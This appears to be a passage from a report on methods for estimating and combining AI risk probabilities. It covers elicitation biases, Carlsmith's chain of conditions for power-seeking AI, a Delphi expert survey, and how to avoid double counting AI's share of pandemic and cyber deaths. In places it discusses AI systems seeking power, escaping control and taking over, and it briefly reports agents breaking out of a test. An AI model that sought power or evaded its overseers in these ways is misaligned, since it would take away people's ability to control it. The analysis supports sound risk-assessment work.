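In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained this more generally by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same thing, but people usually give the longer, "unpacked" description a higher probability. Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers the probability people give the event itself.

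Doctors are prone to this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis and two more diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

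This doesn't tell us which group was right. The long list may have reminded the doctors of appendicitis, in which case unpacking helped. But a second experiment produced answers that could not all be right. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man of 67 with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each for the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
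| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should total 100%. The physicians already knew that a patient might live for another five years, but naming a possibility made them take it more seriously than the possibilities left unnamed.

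The physicians may have taken the question as a hint, assuming that nobody asks about an outcome unless it is fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since the physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes. Medical students who judged the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay, or of dying during it, gave averages of 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people exaggerated whatever they had to judge, these would also have added up to more than 100%. The excess appears when there are more than two possibilities.

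Unpacking can affect decisions too. Medical students read about a patient with fever and a headache. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the text mentioned sinusitis as the only example of a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious conditions.

The effect sometimes reverses when the examples are unusual, because people may then think of the category too narrowly and give it a lower probability than they would have given the plain description. An assessor who illustrates "AI-enabled cyberattack" only with self-spreading programs that attack driverless cars could therefore get a lower estimate than one who gives no examples.

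### The pull towards equal shares

When people divide 100% among several categories, they tend to give the categories nearly equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. Five studies supported this. The bias appeared with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes designing such questions.

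Suppose an expert believes that cyberattacks account for half of all harm from AI, but gives answers halfway between this belief and an equal share for every entry on the list. If the list has cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, an equal share is 33%, so the expert gives cyberattacks about 42%. If the analyst then splits cyberattacks into ransomware, spying and sabotage, three of the five entries are cyberattacks. Their combined equal share is now 60%, so the expert gives them 55% in total, even though the expert's beliefs have not changed.

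Fischhoff and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their car study, where people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations, such as named events coming to mind more easily, do not fully account for the drift. The two biases may well operate together, and questionnaire designers have to allow for both.

The strength of this pull in practice is less certain. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the basic effect but found it more dependent on context than expected. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* looks for ways to reduce the bias by changing how questions are asked. Its model is much like the invented expert, a weighted mixture of evidence and a prior belief.

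The value choices behind a list of risks therefore affect what people compare and can also change their estimates. An easy check is to give different experts lists that are divided differently and compare their estimates. If cyberattacks get 42% on one list and 55% on another, readers should not put much weight on a ten-point gap between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### When splitting improves accuracy

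These experiments show that the form of a question changes the answer, but they mostly don't show whether splitting the question makes the answer more accurate. To test that, researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison group that answers them directly.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate ten quantities. Some answered directly, while others estimated components, which the researchers then multiplied together. To estimate how many pairs of men's trousers a country makes, for instance, one might multiply the number of men by the number of pairs each buys in a year. The researchers expected splitting to help only when the answer was both very large and very uncertain.

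They measured error as a ratio, so that someone who answers 200 or 50 when the truth is 100 is wrong by a factor of two. The averages were:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct answers wrong by a factor of | Split answers wrong by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
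| Car accidents per year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

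Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers, though for shoes and trousers the gain could easily be chance. It improved the estimate for one of the four small numbers and worsened the other three, making the estimate for Argentine immigrants far less accurate.

In MacGregor and Armstrong's study, splitting the judgement into parts cut the median error for the six large numbers from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8, a large, threefold improvement. They describe the gain as roughly twenty-fold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other, which exaggerates it.

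One reason for the gain is that people judge very large numbers poorly. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in an earlier paper that a radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest, when the true figure was 66.5 million. Other researchers cited the wrong number, and nobody questioned it. Someone who separately estimates the number of entrants and the number of cards each sent works with smaller numbers.

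Splitting the Argentine question went wrong because it replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. People disagreed about each component as much as they did about the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong say that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and that errors in the parts should not run in the same direction, because they would then compound.

SaferAI's method includes quantities of both sorts. The number of ransomware attempts in a year is large and uncertain, and an analyst may know something about the number of criminal groups, so the experiment gives some support for splitting it. A probability of 5% isn't extreme in the same way. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that tiny probabilities, such as a person's chance of dying from botulism next year, might also count as extreme, but their questions were all about ordinary quantities.

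### Splitting probabilities

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested probabilities directly. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either outright or by way of a related event. Suppose someone wants the chance that a flight will be late. An analyst could ask for the chance of fog (20%), the chance of a delay if there is fog (70%) and the chance of a delay if there is none (10%). The answer is then:

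0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%

Students were more accurate when they went through these steps than when they answered directly, and their answers were more consistent when they retook the questionnaire. Consistency is a separate benefit from accuracy. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* works out how the random error in a split estimate depends on the parts.

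Other results are less encouraging. In some forecasting experiments, people judged a compound event just as well outright as by estimating its parts and combining them. The blog post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a review of forecasting research that found only a few comparisons between splitting a question and a control group that answered directly. Two of these favoured splitting, but their forecasters were extending a series of past figures, for example by estimating its trend and seasonal swings separately, and no such series exists for AI catastrophes.

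The flight example includes both branches, fog and no fog. Many arguments about AI include only one branch at each step, which makes them easier to follow but also makes mistakes more likely.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known argument of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His subject is AI systems that gain money, computing power or influence in ways nobody intended, because these are useful for almost any goal. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Carlsmith put six conditions in a chain, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

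| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan well and understand the world strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
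| Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%, and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the six numbers have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each (capping the last at 100%) gives 12.7%, almost eight times the 1.6% that results from subtracting ten points from each. Yet few people could say with confidence whether the third condition deserves 40% or 50%. Changes matter most where the probability is low. Raising 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising 95% to 100% increases it by about a twentieth.

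This sensitivity isn't a reason to prefer a direct guess, because someone who says "about 5%" without breaking the estimate into conditions is no more certain and gives critics less to examine. If a critic accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates except the third, which she puts at 80%, her answer is 10.3%. The two then know that they should argue about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, rather than whether companies would want to use them.

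### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, calls one objection to such arguments the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that dividing an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. A favourite example is the American forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump won the following year.

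One success doesn't prove that Silver's 2% was wrong, but his method had recognisable weaknesses. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later stages should go up. Experts who forget this multiply the average chances for each stage and get an estimate that is too low. In the ransomware example, the same mistake turned a true rate of 22.6% into an estimate of 10%.

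People also dislike saying that something is nearly certain. If an expert never gives a probability above 90%, ten steps that are all bound to happen get a combined probability of at most 35%. Splitting the steps further increases the error, though the expert may seem cautious.

The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's third condition has a 60% chance of failing, and his calculation assigns no risk to that case. But even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, careless companies might still deploy dangerous ones. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were 2%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 5.8%, and if it were 10%, the total would rise to 8.3%. The other conditions have neglected branches too, and the chain covers only power-seeking systems, so it excludes, for example, terrorists who use AI to make a virus. That is fine for Carlsmith's purpose,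 but it means his 5% is not an estimate of all the risk from AI.

A defender of chains can reply that multiplication doesn't cause these problems. If each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps, the product is exactly the probability of that route. Carlsmith did make his probabilities conditional, unlike the careless forecaster in the objection. The defender can also point out that someone with a strong opinion about the conclusion can use the "fallacy" to dismiss any low number, even a carefully derived one.

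That reply is right about the mathematics, but the objection is about people's ability to imagine the conditions being met. Carlsmith could have written down the right conditions and still been unable to picture a world in which four of them had already come true.

### Do long lists give answers that are too high?

Sceptics of AI risk can make the opposite complaint. Someone who lists twenty ways in which AI might destroy civilisation and gives each a 1% chance ends up with a total risk of about 18%, even treating them as independent. An expert who thinks a scenario is absurd may still write down 1%, because smaller numbers feel like showing off. Physicians who knew their subject gave four mutually exclusive outcomes for the heart patient in Tel Aviv probabilities that added up to 164%. That error was visible because the outcomes could not total more than 100%, but the probabilities in a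 list of AI disasters have no fixed total to check them against.

The car experiment supports the other side, because it shows that a list that is too short makes people forget what is missing. A longer list may therefore correct one error while introducing another. Which effect is larger depends on whether the extra entries are real dangers that the experts had overlooked or variations on a danger they had already counted. Experiments with cars or patients can't show which is the case for AI.

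The same assessor can get opposite answers by changing which outcome the chain leads to. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster and gets 5%. Suppose someone instead lists four things that humanity must get right to avoid disaster, and gives each an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of getting all four right is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster. Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable on its own. Anyone who produced both would have to work out which probabilities they didn't believe, and whether avoiding disaster requires all four successes.

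Writing out both chains is useful for that reason. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than set one specific diagnosis against a vague "something else". An assessor who describes a disaster in six steps should describe the ways of avoiding it just as fully. Questions with two possible answers seem safer than long lists, since the medical students' averages for the two answers added up to 99%. Keeping both answers at every step also stops assessors from leaving out branches they would otherwise neglect. This requires more questions. Six yes-or-no conditions can produce 64 combinations, though most will be too unlikely to need much thought.

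Experts could also give a direct answer before they see the parts. If the direct answer is 20% and the parts multiply to 5%, the experts have a discrepancy to explain, although it doesn't show which figure is wrong. They may find that the parts omit a route to the harm, or realise that their 20% reflected a general feeling more than an estimate.

In comparative risk assessment, a bias does less harm if it affects every risk equally, so the danger comes from estimating the risks in different ways. Suppose experts underestimate the probability of every step by a tenth. A risk estimated in two steps then comes out at 81% of its true size, and a risk estimated in six steps at 53%. If the two risks are equal, the one with six steps will appear about a third smaller. And if a committee adds up twelve scenarios for AI but asks one virologist for a single number on pandemics, AI may rank as the larger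 risk only because it was split into more scenarios.

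## Can separate estimates be combined into a total?

A committee that adds up its estimates for twelve AI scenarios assumes that addition is the right way to combine them. Whether that assumption holds depends on what the estimates measure and what the committee wants to know.

Suppose an assessor has estimated the risks from two mechanisms over the next five years. She gives a 10% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs $200 billion, and a 5% chance to an accident in which AI agents scramble a payment network's records, costing $300 billion. She could add the expected harms, report only the highest estimate, calculate the chance that at least one disaster happens, or model how the two affect each other.

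### Four ways to combine two estimates

Expected harm is probability times cost, which gives $20 billion for the attack and $15 billion for the accident, or $35 billion together. If the next five years happened 100 times, the attack would happen in ten of those runs and cost $2,000 billion in all, and the accident would happen in five and cost $1,500 billion. The total would be $3,500 billion, an average of $35 billion per run. Adding works because this total is the same whether the accidents fall in the same runs as the attacks or in different ones.

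Expected harms can therefore be added even when the mechanisms are closely related, provided that the assessor counts no loss twice. If attackers cause some of the accidents, she has to decide which of the two estimates should include the harm from them. She also has to express the harms in a common unit. The EPA's work groups faced this problem when they declined to weigh cancer cases against fish deaths.

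Reporting only the highest estimate, here the 10%, is cruder but suits some decisions. If a regulator rejects any system with a risk above a certain limit, one such risk is enough for rejection. Similarly, crossing one threshold in a developer's safety framework is enough to require safeguards. The weakness is that the number of risks makes no difference. With a limit of 10%, a system with five unrelated risks of 9% each would pass, although the chance that at least one of them happens is 38%.

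The chance of at least one disaster is the right figure when one would be as bad as several. Humanity can go extinct only once, for example, and a company that any one of five accidents would bankrupt cares mainly about avoiding all five. If the attack and the accident are independent, the assessor multiplies the chances of avoiding each and subtracts the result from one:

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 14.5%

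Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening and an accident has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is 10% if the accident only happens alongside an attack, and 15% if the two never happen together. In general, the chance of at least one event can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of them all. This range is narrow for two small risks, but it widens quickly as more are added.

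A model with interactions is necessary when one disaster changes the likelihood or the cost of another. Suppose that engineers who are busy with the attack cannot repair the payment records, so that the two together cost an extra $100 billion. The assessor then has to add the expected value of that extra cost:

expected total = $20 billion + $15 billion + chance of both × $100 billion

If the accident and the attack are independent, the chance of both is 0.5% and the total is $35.5 billion. If every accident coincides with an attack, the chance of both is 5% and the total is $40 billion. This method is the most accurate of the four if the assessor has good evidence about the interactions, but she rarely does. A list of 24 risks has 276 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more risks.

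### What 272 experts estimated

The largest set of separate estimates for AI comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. The team used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in Slattery and colleagues' list, in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025.

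For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

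Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. (In places the researchers write "at least 10%".) With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows some of the results:

| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual | Catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
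| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10%. The order at the top of the table means little because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

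These probabilities are very high. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, points out that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But the definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include a series of cyberattacks that cost $101 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause greater losses than that in a year. Forecasting tournaments that asked about far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

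The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some of them volunteered for the study, they rated only the risks they specialised in, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this and describe the results as a summary of beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

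The study also gives each risk an average severity score from 1 to 5, but adding or averaging these scores as if they were amounts of harm would be a mistake. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, while level 5 starts at a million deaths. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm scores 3, but so does a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5, which would kill at least 500,000 people on average. The scores can help to sort a list, but the first rule doesn't apply to them because they are not expected harms.

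### What 24 risks of 5% amount to

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the study's 24 probabilities into a single probability of a catastrophe from AI. They did not ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

A simplified version shows how much the correlation matters. Take 24 risks with a probability of exactly 5% each, slightly less than the experts gave the lowest of them with mitigations:

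| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Typical outcome | Average number of catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They coincide fully | 5% | None, or all 24 together | 1.2 |
| They are independent | 71% | None, one or two | 1.2 |
| They exclude one another as far as possible | 100% | One, sometimes two | 1.2 |

The 71% is 1 − 0.95²⁴. In the last row, the first 20 risks cover every possible future, since 20 × 5% is 100%, so the other four must overlap with them. The average number of catastrophes is 24 × 0.05, or 1.2, in every row, because averages add however the risks are related.

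The same 24 estimates are therefore compatible with a catastrophe being unlikely and with it being certain. A reported total of 71% would reflect the assumption of independence more than the experts' beliefs.

The estimates set a lower bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities under business as usual is right, that chance is at least 21.5%. The estimates don't set a useful upper bound, since 18 risks of 10% each already add up to 180%.

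Further analysis of the existing answers cannot narrow this range. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, so the estimates come from different groups of people, and even a single expert's separate probabilities would not show which catastrophes she expected to happen together. In a future study, researchers could ask directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe. They could also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophic loss of trust in information would be if a catastrophic cyberattack had already happened.

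### One theft, three disasters

A common cause is one condition that makes several mechanisms more likely at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. If criminals stole such a model's weights and removed its safeguards, all three dangers would rise together.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the chance of a theft in the next five years is 10%. After a theft, each of the three disasters has a 41% chance of happening. Without one, each has a 1% chance. The overall probability of each disaster is then:

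0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5%

An assessor who looked at the three mechanisms separately would correctly write down 5% for each. If she then combined them as if they were unrelated, she would get the wrong picture of the whole:

| Outcome | If the three are unrelated | If they share the theft as a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one disaster | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| All three disasters | 0.0125% | 0.69% |

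The common cause makes it more likely that none of the disasters happens, but it also makes it about 55 times as likely that all three happen at once. That could overwhelm hospitals, police forces and governments able to handle any one of them. An emergency planner who assumed the disasters were independent would prepare for too many small crises and too few overwhelming ones.

Common causes also affect the value of safeguards. If better security halves the chance of a theft, each disaster's probability falls from 5% to 3%. A team responsible only for cyberattacks will see a gain of two percentage points and may decide that the security is too expensive. But the same spending also lowers the probability of each of the other two disasters by two points, so the full benefit is three times what that team sees.

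One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, "competitive dynamics", is mainly a common cause of other risks. It means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The race doesn't kill anyone directly, but if a hurried developer released a model that terrorists used to make a weapon, an expert might reasonably count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The last two overlap even without a race. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. So adding up expected harms across the list would overstate the total, even if the experts had judged each entry well.

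The improvements between the two scenarios overlap too. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 10 for competitive dynamics. The total improvement could be much less than 29 points, because one measure, such as requiring developers to test models before release, might account for part of all three reductions.

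A disaster caused by one mechanism can also make a disaster from another less likely. A disastrous cyberattack might frighten governments into restricting powerful models, which would reduce the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic a year later. An assessor who accounted only for common causes would then overestimate how often disasters occur together.

### If AI helps cause a pandemic

The mechanisms by which AI could cause harm overlap with each other and with other hazards. Anyone who compares or adds estimates for AI and pandemics has to decide where to count deaths from a virus that someone designed with an AI model's help.

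American, British and independent assessors have dealt with this in different ways. In 2022 the US Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, which RAND carried out. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI has its own chapter, but much of it concerns AI's effects on the other hazards. For example, a faulty warning system might convince a leader that enemy missiles are on their way, or AI tools might help someone design a pathogen. The chapters on nuclear war and pandemics also discuss AI.

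This overlap does little harm in RAND's assessment, because Willis and colleagues do not calculate a total. They can give a frequency for some natural hazards, such as one supereruption in about 15,000 years. But they call the likelihood for AI deeply uncertain, and the estimates they cite for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Anyone who later estimated the risk in each of the six chapters and added the estimates up would count AI-assisted pandemics and AI-triggered wars twice.

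Willis and colleagues make the necessary distinction in a chart that compares the hazards by the quality of the evidence and the geographical reach of the damage. The chart lists "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from an unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system of broadly human ability or better that pursues the wrong goals. AI's effects on existing risks overlap with the other five hazards almost by definition, but the unaligned system mostly doesn't, because no other chapter would include a system that took power for itself.

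AI is one source of overlap in the assessment, but removing it would not make the other five hazards independent. Willis and colleagues note that a severe pandemic could make war more likely, and that the shock of a very large asteroid impact could set off a supervolcano. They also name influences that all six hazards share, including the pace of technological change and the quality of international coordination.

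### The British register

The British government avoids most of the double counting by listing events. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) explained that the National Risk Register focuses on "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years. The register accounts for slower trends through their effect on how likely or damaging those events are. The government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks.

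The government treats AI mainly as a slow-moving, or chronic, risk. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register, Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. The classification was less firm when AI first appeared in the register, when, according to Tech Monitor, its implications were described as "spanning chronic and acute".

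The latest edition came out in July 2026. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. AI is not among the additions it names, although it presents AI as one reason cyberattacks are spreading and becoming more sophisticated. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights six risks, including a pandemic of an unknown "disease X", a power outage and a terrorist incident, and AI isn't one of them either.

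Under this arrangement, a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would count as a pandemic, and an AI agent that shut down the electricity grid would cause a power outage. Emergency planners are well served by this, since a hospital without electricity needs generators whatever caused the failure. (Events can overlap as well. A terrorist who released a virus would cause both a terrorist incident and a pandemic.)

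However, readers can't see how much AI contributes altogether, because its effects are spread over many entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes that the register is based on a classified assessment, so readers can't work out the total themselves. They don't know, for example, how much of the likelihood of a cyberattack the government attributes to AI. An event that fits no existing entry, such as agents gradually taking over a company's decisions without an obvious emergency, could also go unnoticed unless the analysts of chronic risks identify it.

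### AI as a change to every factor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of meetings that this American think tank held with the Future of Life Institute, uses a formula common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the damage if they succeed. AI can affect all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, making computer systems harder to understand and protect, and leaving people less time to respond. If it made each factor 50% larger, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

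This framework treats AI mostly as a change to other risks instead of a separate risk, which prevents the double counting that could arise from RAND's list. But an assessor can still count AI's effect twice within the formula. Suppose AI helps criminals write more convincing emails. The assessor might raise her estimates of both the threat, because the criminals have become more skilled, and the vulnerability, because employees fall for the emails more often. Both adjustments describe the same change, so only one should go into the calculation.

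The Federation of American Scientists itself calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation, because the factors depend on each other. For example, attackers adapt to defences. The factors are also harder to separate if an AI system escapes control, because poor oversight is then the vulnerability and the system itself is the threat. The think tank's shorter briefing with the same partner, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, therefore separates existing dangers that AI makes worse from new ones that AI systems might pose themselves, which is close to the distinction in RAND's chart.

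### Rows for harms, a column for AI

An assessor can keep the advantages of both approaches by putting each harm in exactly one row, according to the event that directly causes it, and recording AI's contribution in a column. AI gets a row of its own only for harms that fit nowhere else. With invented figures for expected deaths per year, the result might look like this:

| Event that causes the deaths | Expected deaths | Deaths that would not happen without AI |
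| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemics | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Nuclear war | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| AI systems acting outside human control, where no other row applies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 312,000 | 46,000 |

The first column adds up to 312,000 deaths, the total risk from everything on the list. The AI column records uplift and adds up to 46,000, which is AI's share of that total. Adding the two columns together would count AI's share twice. If the assessor had listed AI as a row with 46,000 deaths beside the full figures for pandemics, nuclear war and cyberattacks, the total would have been 348,000, with 36,000 deaths counted twice.

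An assessor counts an AI-assisted pandemic as a pandemic when adding up the list of hazards, and as part of the risk from AI when estimating what AI contributes. Disease studies make a similar distinction between causes of death and risk factors.

A foundation can compare 46,000 AI deaths with 200,000 pandemic deaths, but 30,000 deaths are in both figures. To avoid the overlap, it can compare the 46,000 with the 170,000 pandemic deaths that don't involve AI. Either comparison is fair if the foundation tells readers which one it is using. If it funds both a vaccine programme and a safeguard in AI models, it can't simply add the deaths each would prevent on its own, because both might prevent some of the same 30,000.

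If an AI-assisted pandemic led to a war, the people who died in the fighting would go in the row for war, because war directly caused their deaths. The estimate for pandemics must then leave them out. Assigning all the deaths to the first event would also work, but the people who estimate the different rows must agree on one rule before they start.

The AI column can be divided further by mechanism, into deaths that depend on misuse, deaths that depend on systems escaping control, and so on. These categories may overlap, as deaths from smoking and air pollution do. An assessor deciding which safeguards would help can record the same death under several mechanisms, but she must count it only once in the column's total.

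AI can also prevent deaths, and the column has to show whether it includes them. Willis and colleagues expect AI to help with vaccines and asteroid detection. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks cause 30,000 expected pandemic deaths a year while AI-designed vaccines prevent 40,000. AI then saves a net 10,000 lives a year, the relevant number for someone asking whether the world would be safer without the technology. A developer deciding whether to block requests for help with viruses needs the 30,000 figure, because blocking those requests could prevent many of those deaths without giving up the vaccines.

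## Should AI be assessed as one risk or as many?

A foundation can compare AI with pandemics in a table with a single AI column, but someone still has to estimate the numbers in that column. They can study each mechanism separately or judge the danger of an AI system as a whole. People who favour separate assessments emphasise how different the mechanisms are. Their critics point out that the mechanisms all involve the same systems, companies and decisions.

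### Different causes, evidence and remedies

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that a single licensing body could handle the full range of risks from advanced AI. Such an agency would need biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, and lawyers and statisticians to judge whether it treats loan applicants unfairly.

The best remedy may also lie outside AI. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes AI as an amplifier of existing systemic risks, and objects to presenting AI-assisted biological weapons as an "AI safety" problem to solve through methods such as alignment. It cites a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Vaccines and hospitals protect people whether an epidemic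 comes from animals, a laboratory accident or an AI-assisted attack.

Supporters of a joint assessment can reply that developers should still act even when a remedy exists outside AI. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is much faster than building hospitals, and a company can use similar training for requests for help with viruses and hacking.

The evidence differs between mechanisms too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates for AI risks that analysts can model and systematic qualitative analysis for those they can't. Analysts have police records for ransomware but nothing similar for a gradual loss of human control. To produce one total, they would have to invent a number for loss of control or leave it out. Separate assessment avoids this, but people setting budgets may well favor risks with numerical estimates over those described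 only in words.

### Evidence for one step of a pathway

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. In its example of a pathway to permanent disaster, hazardous AI activity has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot recover.

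The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can get out of a test, which is evidence about the early part of this path. It provides very little evidence about whether people would fail to stop an attack on electricity grids, or whether a damaged society could rebuild. Someone who keeps only an overall estimate might raise it after the breach without asking which steps had become more likely.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint about "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will cause catastrophe or extinction. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, want people to examine the actual pathways and the assumptions behind the numbers. They also call misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. But many researchers would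 call the first case misuse, so the complaint is a better argument for separating the two mechanisms than for abandoning the idea of misalignment.

A defender of overall estimates can answer that the later steps may be likely even though nobody has observed them. Nobody can wait for evidence of extinction before acting. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring earlier steps, such as the chance that staff notice a particular dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can stop it once they notice. Researchers could estimate both for today's systems, but the results might not apply to more capable ones.

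### Four pathways and a missing formula

Sienicki and Sienicki's model has four pathways to catastrophe, each with its own list of factors:

| Pathway | Factors in the model |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomous misalignment | Capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment, weak safeguards |
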